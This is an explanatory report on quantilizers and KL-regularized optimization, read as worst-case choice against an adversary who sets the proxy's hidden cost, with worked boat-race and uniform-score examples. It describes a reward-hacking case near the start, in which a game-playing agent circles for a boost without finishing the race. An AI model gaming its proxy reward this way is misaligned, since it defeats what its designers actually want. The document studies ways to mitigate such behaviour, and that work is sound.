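# Minimax interpretations of quantilization and KL-regularized optimization

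## Soft optimizers, ambiguity and worst-case choice

Soft optimization, or mild optimization, covers any scheme in which an agent deliberately stops short of the highest score it could reach. AI safety researchers study such schemes because the score usually differs from what the designers want, and a strong optimizer tends to find the cases where they differ. One such agent, a quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Another, a KL-regularized agent, maximizes its score minus a penalty for straying from trusted behaviour. In decision theory, both agents can also be described as making the choice of a cautious planner who expects an opponent to have tampered with the score, within limits.

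### Proxies, hidden costs and trusted actions

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned by trial and error to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got its highest score by moving in a small fixed circle to hit one boost, without finishing the race.

The game score is the *proxy utility* U, the quantity the agent optimizes. The *true utility* V is what the designers want, in this case presumably a finished race. The *hidden cost* c = U − V is the amount by which the proxy overrates an action. It is large for circling and small for ordinary racing. The designers do not know c, so they cannot subtract it from the score.

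Designers may still know a range of behaviour in which the hidden cost c is usually small. The *base distribution* γ represents this range as a probability distribution over actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper*, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Carey takes γ from human demonstrations and assumes that the average hidden cost of actions drawn from γ is at most k, or E_γ[c] ≤ k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will show them in the demonstrations. Individual actions in γ can still be terrible. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the appeal of quantilizing as letting designers trust a class of actions without trusting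 any single action in it.

### Two ways to stop short

An agent's *policy* p gives the probability with which it takes each action. A quantilizer with *quantile* q ranks actions by U and samples from γ restricted to the top fraction q:

p(a) = γ(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and p(a) = 0 below it.

If the cut-off splits an action's probability, that action receives whatever probability remains. At q = 1 the quantilizer is identical to γ, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches always choosing the best-scoring action that γ can produce.

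KL-regularized choice maximizes

E_p[U] − λ·KL(p‖γ),

where KL(p‖γ) measures how far p has moved from γ (the definition follows below) and λ is the price of each unit of movement. The solution is p(a) = γ(a)·e^{U(a)/λ}/Z, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A high λ keeps the agent near γ, and a low one brings it close to plain maximization.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, uses this objective. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then train the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which serves as γ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents this objective and its exponential solution as standard. It also cites the usual evidence that, as training goes on,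 the reward model's score drifts away from that of a stronger "gold" model that stands in for human judgement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that succeeded without the penalty, and objects that a KL limit leaves the agent maximizing the same faulty proxy over a smaller region.

The table illustrates both formulas with invented numbers for three actions in a novice's boat race. The quantilizer uses q = 0.2, and the KL-regularized agent uses λ = 1.

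| | Run aground | Finish the race | Circle for the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution γ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Proxy utility U | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True utility V | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden cost c | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer's p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL-regularized p | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |

The quantilizer samples from the top 20% of γ. Circling supplies half of that and finishing the race supplies the other half, so each gets probability 0.5. For the KL-regularized agent, the weights γ·e^{U} are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739. Dividing them by their sum, 2.326, gives the probabilities in the last row.

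A pure maximizer circles forever and earns a true utility of 0. Copying the novice earns 0.4 on average, the KL-regularized agent 0.467 and the quantilizer 0.5. Soft optimization does best here, but the ranking depends on how bad circling is. If circling also wrecked the boat and had a true utility of −1, the novice would average 0.3, the KL-regularized agent 0.15, the quantilizer 0 and the maximizer −1. Both soft optimizers would then do better than maximizing but worse than copying the novice.

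### Measuring the distance from γ

The basic quantity is the *density ratio* p(a)/γ(a), which is how many times likelier an action is under the policy than under the base distribution. For the quantilizer in the table, the ratios are 0, 1.25 and 5. A quantilizer's ratio never exceeds 1/q, which is 5 here.

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under p, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio. Its unit is the *nat*, so λ is a price per nat. For the same quantilizer,

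KL(p‖γ) = 0.5·ln 1.25 + 0.5·ln 5 ≈ 0.92 nats.

The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the density ratio under γ. The ratio always averages 1 under γ, so the calculation is

0.5·(0 − 1)² + 0.4·(1.25 − 1)² + 0.1·(5 − 1)² = 2.125.

About three quarters of that, 1.6 out of 2.125, comes from the one action that the quantilizer makes five times more likely. The chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence, which grows only with their logarithm. Both are zero when p = γ and infinite when p gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under γ.

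For agents that act over many steps, some authors measure the same divergences between *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that policies visit over time.

### Risk, ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Economists distinguish risk, where the chooser has a probability for each outcome, as with a fair coin, from *ambiguity*, where the chooser has no single probability distribution worth trusting. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) credits Keynes with the first model of beliefs that no probabilities can represent. Writers often trace the distinction to Frank Knight's 1921 contrast between risk and uncertainty, but the paper points out that Knight thought people would form probability estimates in both cases.

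The best-known illustration is in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. Most also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black, and the second requires black to be more likely than red, since yellow counts equally in both bets. People seem to want a known chance, which is one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow.

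Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, turned this into a rule. The chooser keeps a whole set of probability distributions, computes the expected utility of each option under every member, and scores the option by the lowest result. The best option is the one whose lowest result is highest, hence *maxmin*. The usual name for the set over which the worst case runs is the *ambiguity set*. In the urn, the chance of black may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so the worst-case chances of winning are:

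- red: 1/3
- black: 0
- red or yellow: 1/3
- black or yellow: 2/3

The rule therefore reproduces both of the common preferences.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person chooses by this rule, for some utility function and some set of distributions, exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. One axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, matters for soft optimizers: if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn example, a bet on black or on yellow alone has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, but letting a fair coin choose between the two bets gives a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains. Randomizing can beat the best fixed option against a set of distributions, though never against a single known one. This is one reason a worst-case planner might want to sample actions as a quantilizer does.

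### An opponent who picks the cost

For an agent with a faulty proxy, the hidden cost c is unknown, and the ambiguity set contains every cost function the designers consider possible. Carey writes the problem as a maximum over policies of a minimum over errors. In this report's notation, the agent's guaranteed payoff is max_p min_c E_p[U − c], where c must satisfy E_γ[c] ≤ k.

This can be read as a game in which the agent first announces a policy p. An adversary sees p, but not the action drawn from it, and picks the c in the allowed set that hurts the agent most. In the boat race, suppose k = 0.2 and costs can't be negative. If the agent always circles, the adversary sets c = 2 on circling and 0 elsewhere. This uses the whole allowance, because γ circles a tenth of the time, and leaves the agent with 2 − 2 = 0. If the agent always finishes the race, the adversary can set a cost of only 0.5,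 because γ finishes four times as often, and the agent is left with 0.5. With the same allowance, the adversary can do more damage to a policy that relies on actions γ rarely takes. Taylor proved that a quantilizer is the agent's best policy against non-negative costs under such a limit.

Nobody has to exist who plays the adversary's part. Its moves stand for errors the designers cannot rule out.

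### From a penalty to an opponent

The KL-regularized agent's formula contains a penalty but no opponent. Convex duality can be used to introduce one, because it expresses a convex (bowl-shaped) function as the maximum of all the straight lines that stay on or below it. For example, the line of slope s that just touches x² is s·x − s²/4, so x² is the maximum of s·x − s²/4 over all slopes s. At x = 3, slope 6 gives 18 − 9 = 9, which equals x², while slope 4 gives only 12 − 4 = 8.

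A penalty D(p) on policies is bowl-shaped in the same sense, with p in place of x. A "slope" now assigns a number c(a) to each action, and the "line" is the average E_p[c] lowered by an offset D*(c) that keeps it under the penalty. Mathematicians call D* the *convex conjugate* of D. The penalty is then the largest value of E_p[c] − D*(c) over all c. Subtracting it from the proxy turns the maximum into a minimum:

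E_p[U] − D(p) = the smallest value, over all c, of E_p[U − c] + D*(c).

On the right-hand side, c is a hidden cost. An adversary chooses c to lower the agent's payoff but must give up D*(c) to do so. Because the two sides are equal, maximizing the penalized score on the left is equivalent to optimizing against this adversary.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out this adversarial interpretation for the KL divergence and a wider family of regularizers. The quantilizer's adversary has a fixed allowance, while the KL adversary incurs a penalty, an average under γ of an exponential of c/λ, so each further increase in an error adds more to the penalty than the last. This penalty is infinite for a *heavy-tailed error*, whose extreme values are too likely for any exponential average to be finite.

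Different penalties correspond to different adversaries. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving a chi-squared penalty from an assumed correlation between proxy and true reward. The adversary can also alter the agent's model of the world instead of the reward, as in the economists' *multiplier preferences*, which penalize the adversary by θ per nat of relative entropy from a reference model.

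### A running example

Three actions are too few to compare the two schemes properly, so suppose instead that U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for actions drawn from γ. Half of them then score above 0.5, and a tenth score above 0.9.

A quantilizer then draws scores uniformly between 1 − q and 1, with an average of 1 − q/2. A KL-regularized agent draws a score u with density proportional to e^{u/λ}, with an average of 1/(1 − e^{−1/λ}) − λ, which is very close to 1 − λ when λ is small. With q = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, both agents have an average proxy score of 0.90.

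| | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | KL-regularized, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average U | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 10 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The quantilizer never takes an action that scores below 0.8, while the KL-regularized agent takes one about 14% of the time. But the KL-regularized agent puts more probability than the quantilizer on the highest-scoring actions, making them up to ten times as likely as they are under γ.

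Whether the quantilizer or the KL-regularized agent is safer depends on where the hidden error lies, which can't be determined from U. If most of the error lies in the top hundredth of scores, the quantilizer has less exposure to it. If it lies just above 0.8, the KL-regularized agent has less. Under the worst-case interpretation, each formula assumes something about where the error lies, and whoever sets q or λ makes that assumption, knowingly or not. Brekelmans and colleagues note that people also justify such penalties as an aid to training or as a form of probabilistic inference, neither of which involves an adversary. The worst-case interpretation may give designers a reason to build a soft optimizer, or it may only identify the errors they would have to fear for that choice to make sense.

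## The quantilizer's cost bound and the game it solves

Jessica Taylor worked out what choosing a quantile assumes about the hidden cost. According to GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, she published a result about quantilizers and cost in September 2015, and in January 2016 she presented quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimize it. The 2015 result bounds a quantilizer's cost as a multiple of γ's. The 2016 version adds an adversary and derives q from k, the limit on the average hidden cost under γ.

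### At most 1/q times the cost of γ

Let p be the policy of a q-quantilizer and c any cost function that is never negative. Taylor's bound is

E_p[c] ≤ (1/q)·E_γ[c].

Carey proves the bound by showing that p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. Actions above the cut-off have p(a) = γ(a)/q, and actions below it have p(a) = 0. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most γ(a)/q because the actions at or above the cut-off have a combined probability of at least q under γ. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the bound.

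Multiplying by c(a) preserves the inequality only because c(a) is nonnegative. Carey shows that the guarantee no longer holds if errors of either sign can be arbitrarily large.

As MIRI put it, relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much on average as relying on γ, and relying on a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The boat race shows that these multiples can't be any smaller. The novice circles a tenth of the time at a hidden cost of 2, so γ has an average hidden cost of 0.2. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 circles half the time, so its average hidden cost is 1, exactly five times as much.

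Designers can use the bound without knowing the hidden cost or listing the ways an action could go wrong. But the bound is a multiple of γ's own cost, so it guarantees little if γ is already dangerous.

### Only a capped density ratio gives this guarantee

Taylor also proved the converse. Suppose that some policy p, not necessarily a quantilizer, satisfies the bound for every non-negative cost. Pick any action a* and consider the cost function that equals 1 on a* and 0 everywhere else. Its average is p(a*) under the policy and γ(a*) under the base distribution, so the bound becomes

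p(a*) ≤ γ(a*)/q.

Since a* could be any action, the density ratio is at most 1/q everywhere. A guarantee against every non-negative cost is therefore equivalent to a cap on the density ratio.

One consequence is that the policy can never take an action that γ never takes. Another is that if γ spreads its probability over a continuous range, the policy can't always take the same action, because each individual action has probability zero under γ and the density ratio would be infinite. Carey points out in the 2019 post *When to use quantilization* that this rules out not only plain maximizers but also agents that add a bonus for resembling the demonstrations to the proxy score and then take the action with the highest total. An adversary can put an unlimited cost on that action. A KL-regularized agent avoids this problem, at least when U has an upper limit, because its penalty applies to the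 whole distribution and so makes it randomize.

### The highest score under the cap

Many policies, including γ itself, keep the density ratio at or below 1/q. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected U of these policies.

The cap limits the probability of action a to at most γ(a)/q, and the agent's probabilities must sum to 1. To get the highest average score, the agent should give the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then do the same for the next best, and continue until it has assigned all the probability. The result is a quantilizer.

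To check that no other policy does better, let Q be the quantilizer, t its cut-off score and p any other policy under the same cap. Consider the product

(Q(a) − p(a))·(U(a) − t)

for each action. Above the cut-off, Q(a) is at its limit, so Q(a) ≥ p(a) and both factors are at least zero. Below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0, so both factors are zero or negative and the product is again at least zero. At the cut-off the second factor is zero. The products therefore add up to at least zero. Since Q and p both have a total probability of 1, the terms with t cancel, which leaves E_Q[U] − E_p[U] ≥ 0.

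A commenter on the short introduction *Explained simply quantilizers* regards this theorem as the important part of Taylor's work. The usual KL penalty already keeps a policy close to a safe one. The theorem adds that quantilizing is the right way to do this when the designers can specify a safe policy but know only that the cost is never negative.

Another comment there describes how to build a quantilizer. The agent draws many actions from γ, scores them and finds the score that only a fraction q of them exceed. It then draws from γ again until an action scores higher than that, which takes 1/q draws on average. A simpler method is to draw N actions and take the best. This also satisfies Taylor's bound, with N in place of 1/q, because the agent can take action a only if a is among the N draws, which has probability at most N·γ(a). The average score is lower, though. When U is uniform between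 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages 0.909, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

### From a multiple to a fixed allowance

None of this determines q. Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), objects that designers can't choose q by capping the cost, since they know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Taylor's adversarial version gets around this by assuming something about the proxy instead. Its error is small on average for actions drawn from γ:

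E_γ[|U − V|] ≤ k.

The adversary now chooses V directly, within this limit. It never sets V above U, because that would help the agent and use up part of the limit. The hidden cost is therefore never negative, and the limit becomes the familiar E_γ[c] ≤ k.

Putting a cost of c(a) on action a uses γ(a)·c(a) of the allowance and takes p(a)·c(a) away from the agent. Each unit of allowance spent on an action therefore does p(a)/γ(a) units of damage, which is the density ratio. The adversary does best by spending everything where the ratio is highest, and the total damage is k·max(p/γ). Against this adversary, the agent has to maximize

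E_p[U] − k·max(p/γ).

The proxy score of an action has no effect on how much damage a unit of allowance can do there.

For any given maximum ratio 1/q, the policy with the highest E_p[U] is the q-quantilizer, by the optimality theorem. The agent's problem therefore reduces to choosing one number, q, to maximize

G(q) = (average U of the q-quantilizer) − k/q.

G(q) is the quantilizer's guarantee, the lowest expected true utility it can have. *When to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with a related observation. Each value of q gives the highest expected proxy score for a given worst-case cost, so a planner who wants to maximize the score minus the cost never needs any other kind of policy.

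A quantilizer has the same ratio, 1/q, for every action above its cut-off, so the adversary does k/q damage whether it puts its whole allowance on one of these actions or spreads it over all of them.

### Finding the cut-off

The quantilizer's average score is the total score of the top fraction q of γ, weighted by γ, divided by q. So

G(q) = (total score of the top fraction − k)/q.

The allowance k acts as a fixed charge that the group shares. A larger group has a smaller charge per member but also lets in lower scores. Admitting one more action raises the average after the charge if the action's score is above that average, and lowers it if the score is below. The group should therefore grow until the score at the cut-off, t, equals the guarantee G(q). Substituting t for G(q) and multiplying by q gives

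total score of the top fraction − q·t = k.

The left-hand side adds up how far each action in the group exceeds t, weighted by γ. Writing (x)₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise, this is

E_γ[(U − t)₊] = k.

The equation determines t from γ, U and k. The best quantile q is the fraction of γ that scores above t, and the guaranteed value is t. Taylor's agent can also decline to act, for a payoff of 0, so it acts only if t is positive.

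In the boat race, the designers' limit was k = 0.2. Circling scores 2 and finishing scores 1, so for a cut-off between 0 and 1 the equation is

0.1·(2 − t) + 0.4·(1 − t) = 0.2,

and t = 0.8. Finishing and circling both score above 0.8, and together they make up half of γ, so q = 0.5. The agent finishes the race 80% of the time and circles 20% of the time. Its average proxy score is 1.2 and its worst-case cost is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves the guaranteed 0.8. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees only 0.5, the same as always finishing, and copying the novice guarantees 0.4.

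No policy can guarantee an average true utility above t, because the adversary, even if it has to announce its cost function first, can choose c = (U − t)₊. This cost uses exactly the adversary's allowance, by the equation for t. It lowers the true utility of every action that scored above t to exactly t, and leaves every other action at its score, which is t or less. In the boat race, the adversary would put a cost of 1.2 on circling and 0.2 on finishing, making both worth 0.8.

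### When the answer is to copy γ, or to maximize

The average excess E_γ[(U − t)₊] rises as t falls, and when t reaches the lowest score in γ, it equals E_γ[U] − min U, the gap between the average and the lowest score. If k is at least this gap, the solution is t = E_γ[U] − k, which is at or below the lowest score. The best quantile is then q = 1, and the agent copies the base distribution. In the boat race this happens once k reaches 0.6.

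So copying γ is best when the scores within γ differ little compared with the error the designers fear. Carey gives the limiting case where U is completely flat, so departing from γ gains no score and can only do harm.

Carey also argues that pure maximization is almost never optimal when k is above zero. As q shrinks towards 0, the worst-case cost k/q grows without limit, and the average score could only keep up if U had an infinite average under γ. This argument applies when γ covers a continuous range of actions. With only a few actions, q doesn't need to go below the probability that γ gives to the highest-scoring action, and a small enough k can make it optimal to take that action every time. In the boat race, any k below 0.1 gives a cut-off above 1, and the agent circles on every run. The average hidden cost in the example is actually 0.2, so designers who set k below 0.1 would get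 a true utility of 0 from an agent that followed the rule exactly.

### The running example

Suppose again that U is uniform between 0 and 1 under γ, and that the designers trust the proxy to within k = 0.005 on average. The average excess over a cut-off t is then (1 − t)²/2. Setting this equal to k gives

t = 1 − √(2k) and q = √(2k).

For k = 0.005, q = √(2k) = 0.1 and t = 0.90. The agent samples from the top tenth of γ, where U averages 0.95. The adversary's best reply imposes a cost of 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, which leaves the guaranteed 0.90. Because q is proportional to the square root of k, quadrupling the allowance only doubles q, to 0.2.

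| q | Average U | Worst-case cost k/q | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

A 0.01-quantilizer and an agent that copies γ have the same guarantee, 0.495. The copier loses almost nothing to the adversary but scores only 0.5 on average, while the 0.01-quantilizer scores nearly the maximum on average but can lose about half of that. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score by only 0.045 and the worst-case cost by 0.45. At q = 0.005 the guarantee falls just below zero, so an agent that could earn 0 by doing nothing should prefer that.

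The KL-regularized agent with λ = 0.1 has a largest density ratio of 10, so its worst-case cost is 0.05, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's. Its average score is only 0.90, which leaves a guarantee of 0.85. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 has the same average score but a guarantee of 0.875. Gillen defines an effective q for any policy, which equals 1 divided by its largest density ratio. The KL-regularized agent's effective q is therefore 0.1, but it scores lower on average than the 0.1-quantilizer and gets no extra protection in return. This comparison holds only against an adversary with a fixed allowance, not against the adversary that corresponds to the KL penalty.

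### Why the very top actions stay in

If high scores are suspect, the highest ones would seem to be the most suspect. GreaterWrong's *Mild Optimization* index lists a 2023 question by Alex Altair that asks why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. For instance, an agent might sample only between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

Under Taylor's assumption this makes the guarantee worse. In the running example, such an agent samples from only 9% of γ, so its density ratio rises from 10 to about 11.1 and its worst-case cost from 0.05 to about 0.056. Its average score falls from 0.95 to 0.945, so the guarantee is about 0.889, compared with 0.90 for the plain 0.1-quantilizer. Taking only the 99th-percentile action would be far worse, because a policy that always takes the same action from a continuous range has no guarantee.

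The adversary can put its entire allowance on the top hundredth, so the game already accounts for the possibility that the errors are concentrated there. But those errors use up the allowance at the same rate as errors anywhere else. If the agent leaves out the top hundredth, its probability shifts to the remaining actions, and the adversary can put the same allowance on those instead.

Trimming is worthwhile if the designers believe the proxy's error on the highest-scoring actions can be larger than the average limit suggests. Suppose the proxy might overrate every action above 0.99 by an extra 0.2 that doesn't count toward the allowance of 0.005. The plain 0.1-quantilizer takes such actions a tenth of the time, so its guarantee falls by 0.02 to 0.88. An agent that samples scores between 0.89 and 0.99 avoids the extra error. Its average score is 0.94 and its worst-case cost is 0.05, so it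 guarantees 0.89, and no policy can guarantee more.

Gillen reaches a similar result with a less artificial assumption. His designers have a probability distribution over the true utility of each policy, for example one learned from labelled examples of people performing tasks, and a limit on how improbable the true values are under it, averaged over γ. They could get this limit by testing the learned distribution on held-out examples. A bound on the average distance between proxy and true utility, like Taylor's, always leads to a quantilizer, but in Gillen's toy examples the best policy sometimes excludes the highest-scoring actions too. This is because the two bounds treat uncertainty differently. Under Taylor's bound, an error of 0.2 uses the same amount of the allowance for any two actions that are equally likely under γ. Under Gillen's, it uses little where the designers' estimate is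 vague, because such an error is not very surprising there, and a lot where the estimate is precise. If the estimates for the top-scoring actions are vague, the adversary can lower their true utility while using little of the allowance, and the agent may do better by avoiding them.

In the example with the extra error of 0.2, the trimmed policy is still a quantilizer that ranks actions by a corrected score. Subtracting 0.2 from every score above 0.99 moves those actions down to about 0.8, so the top tenth of the corrected ranking is the band from 0.89 to 0.99. Designers who have a specific reason to distrust the highest scores can therefore lower those scores before they quantilize. If they know only that the average error under γ is small, trimming the top makes the guarantee worse.

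## The KL penalty as a game against reward errors

The quantilizer's adversary has a fixed allowance and uses it only to make actions worse than they look. The KL-regularized agent's adversary has a different limit and can also make actions better than they look.

### The exponential solution and its value

To see why the exponential policy p*(a) = γ(a)·e^{U(a)/λ}/Z, with Z = E_γ[e^{U/λ}], maximizes the penalized score, take logarithms:

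U(a) = λ·ln(p*(a)/γ(a)) + λ·ln Z.

Substituting this for U in the objective and collecting terms gives, for any policy p,

E_p[U] − λ·KL(p‖γ) = λ·ln Z − λ·KL(p‖p*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest at p = p*, where it equals

λ·ln Z = λ·ln E_γ[e^{U/λ}].

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe this value as a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff the agent would accept in place of its uncertain choice. It approaches the average of U under γ as λ grows, and the maximum of U under γ as λ shrinks to zero. In the running example, where U is uniform between 0 and 1, it is 0.54 at λ = 1, 0.77 at λ = 0.1 and 0.95 at λ = 0.01.

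### Which errors the penalty covers

The same identity holds for any function in place of U. With the hidden cost c, it implies that E_p[c] − λ·KL(p‖γ) can never exceed λ·ln E_γ[e^{c/λ}]. Rearranged, this is the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*:

E_p[c] ≤ λ·KL(p‖γ) + λ·ln E_γ[e^{c/λ}].

It limits the cost under the agent's policy using only the policy's distance from γ and the behaviour of the cost under γ. Subtracting both sides from E_p[U] gives a lower limit on the true utility:

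E_p[U − c] ≥ E_p[U] − λ·KL(p‖γ) − λ·ln E_γ[e^{c/λ}].

The last term can't hurt the agent if

E_γ[e^{c/λ}] ≤ 1.

Brekelmans and colleagues show that this condition defines the adversary's ambiguity set. For every cost function that meets it, the agent's expected true utility is at least its penalized score, which the designers can calculate from the faulty proxy.

The condition also cannot be loosened, because if the average exceeds 1 for some cost c, the policy proportional to γ·e^{c/λ} has an expected cost greater than its penalty. The allowed errors are therefore exactly those whose expected cost is at most the penalty for every policy.

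For a given policy p, the worst allowed error is

c(a) = λ·ln(p(a)/γ(a)).

The adversary does the most damage by subtracting c = λ log(p/γ) from the reward of each action. The average of c under p is exactly λ·KL(p‖γ), so the guarantee holds with equality. This choice also reaches the adversary's limit, because e^{c/λ} is then the density ratio p/γ, which averages 1 under γ. It lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than γ does and raises the reward of actions that the agent takes less often. The change grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. At λ = 0.1, the reward falls by 0.23 for an action that the agent makes ten times as likely as γ does, and by 0.46 for one that it makes a hundred times as likely.

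Ortega and Lee derived the game in a slightly different form. Their adversary can choose any cost function but is penalized by the average of e^{c/λ} under γ. Its best choice is λ·ln(λ·p/γ), which differs from the formula above by the same constant for every action, so it leads to the same policy. Brekelmans and colleagues subtract 1 from the average and multiply by λ. They prove that the penalty is then zero at the adversary's best choice, which is why a limit can replace the penalty.

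Brekelmans and colleagues also build on a 2021 theorem by Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka that covers any convex penalty, not just KL. An agent with such a penalty gets the same value as an ordinary maximizer whose reward function an adversary has already changed, once the adversary's own penalty for the change is added. The same penalty can come from more than one ambiguity set. Brekelmans and colleagues note that Derman, Geist and Mannor obtained the KL penalty in 2021 from a smaller set, which limits the error on each action separately. Using the penalty protects against the larger set, whether or not the designer had those errors in mind.

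### Indifference

For the optimal policy p*, the worst error is U(a) − λ·ln Z. Subtracting it from the proxy gives every action a true utility of λ·ln Z, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Ortega and Lee identify this *indifference condition* as a familiar property of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

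To see why the game settles there, suppose one action were still worth more than the rest. The agent would take it more often, its density ratio would rise, and the adversary would lower its reward until the advantage disappeared. The optimal policy also gives some probability to every action that γ can produce. If the agent never took one of these actions, the adversary could raise that action's reward without limit and lose nothing, and the agent would then want to take it.

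Because the worst error gives all actions equal reward, no other policy can guarantee more than λ·ln Z. The KL-regularized agent is therefore a maxmin agent, and its ambiguity set depends only on γ and λ.

The quantilizer's adversary only lowers high scores to the cut-off t, whereas the KL adversary also raises low scores to the common value. A quantilizer can therefore ignore everything below its cut-off, while a KL-regularized agent still occasionally takes low-scoring actions.

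In the boat race with λ = 1, the common value is ln 2.326 ≈ 0.844. The adversary lowers the reward for circling by 1.156 and for finishing by 0.156, and raises the reward for running aground by 0.844.

In the running example at λ = 0.1, the calculation is:

- Z = (e^{10} − 1)/10 ≈ 2,203, so λ·ln Z ≈ 0.77.
- The average proxy score is 0.90 and the KL divergence is 1.30 nats, so the penalty is 0.13 and the guarantee is 0.90 − 0.13 = 0.77.
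- The worst error on an action that scores u is u − 0.77.

The best-scoring action loses 0.23 and the worst-scoring action gains 0.77, so both end up worth 0.77. Actions that score 0.77 keep their value, because the agent takes them exactly as often as γ does.

Against the same adversary, any other policy p has a guarantee of E_p[U] − λ·KL(p‖γ), which is lower than p*'s guarantee of 0.77 by λ·KL(p‖p*). The table compares these guarantees with those against the quantilizer's adversary.

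| Policy | Fixed allowance, k = 0.005 | KL adversary, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| KL-regularized, λ = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Copy of γ | 0.495 | 0.50 |

The 0.1-quantilizer is the best policy in the first game, and the KL-regularized agent is the best in the second. Against the KL adversary, the best quantilizer has q = 0.2, but it still guarantees less than the KL-regularized agent. Quantilizers do worse because they never take most of the actions in γ. The adversary can raise the rewards of those actions without increasing the quantilizer's reward, which lets it further lower the rewards of the actions the quantilizer does take.

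Indifference holds only for the optimal policy. Brekelmans and colleagues use it as a test of optimality, checking in a small grid world that the altered values of the actions in each state are equal. When an agent acts over many steps, an action's value includes expected later reward, and the value the actions share may differ from state to state.

Some other penalties violate the condition. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with two equally likely actions worth 1.1 and 0.8, using a penalty equal to half the chi-squared divergence with a coefficient of 0.1. The agent always takes the better action. The adversary lowers that action's value to 1.05 and raises the other's to only 0.95, so the agent still prefers the better one. With a KL penalty and the same coefficient, the agent takes the better action about 95% of the time, and both actions end up worth 1.04.

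### Raising some rewards to lower others

The KL adversary can't lower every reward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so E_γ[e^{c/λ}] ≤ 1 implies E_γ[c] ≤ 0. For actions drawn from γ, the proxy is therefore too low on average, or exactly right, under every allowed error. In the running example, the worst error averages −0.27 under γ.

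For example, in the grid world, the agent gets 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary reduces the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. This is an odd description of a faulty proxy, because a designer who worries about reward hacking usually fears that some action is much worse than it looks, and has no reason to think that actions that look bad are actually good.

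Taylor assumes that the hidden cost is never negative. Such a cost falls outside the ambiguity set if it is positive for any action to which γ gives positive probability, and the guarantee then needs the last term of the inequality, λ·ln E_γ[e^{c/λ}]. In the boat race at λ = 1, circling has a hidden cost of 2, so E_γ[e^{c/λ}] is 0.9 + 0.1·e² ≈ 1.64, and its logarithm is 0.49. Subtracting this lowers the guarantee from 0.844 to 0.35. The agent's true utility is 0.467, which is below the original guarantee but above the corrected one.

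The size of this correction depends on how concentrated the cost is. In the running example at λ = 0.1, suppose that the average hidden cost under γ is 0.005, as it was for the quantilizer:

- A cost of 0.05 on the top tenth of scores gives a correction of 0.006, so the guarantee is 0.763. The agent's actual true utility is 0.87.
- A cost of 0.5 on the top hundredth gives a correction of 0.09, so the guarantee is 0.68. The actual true utility is 0.85.

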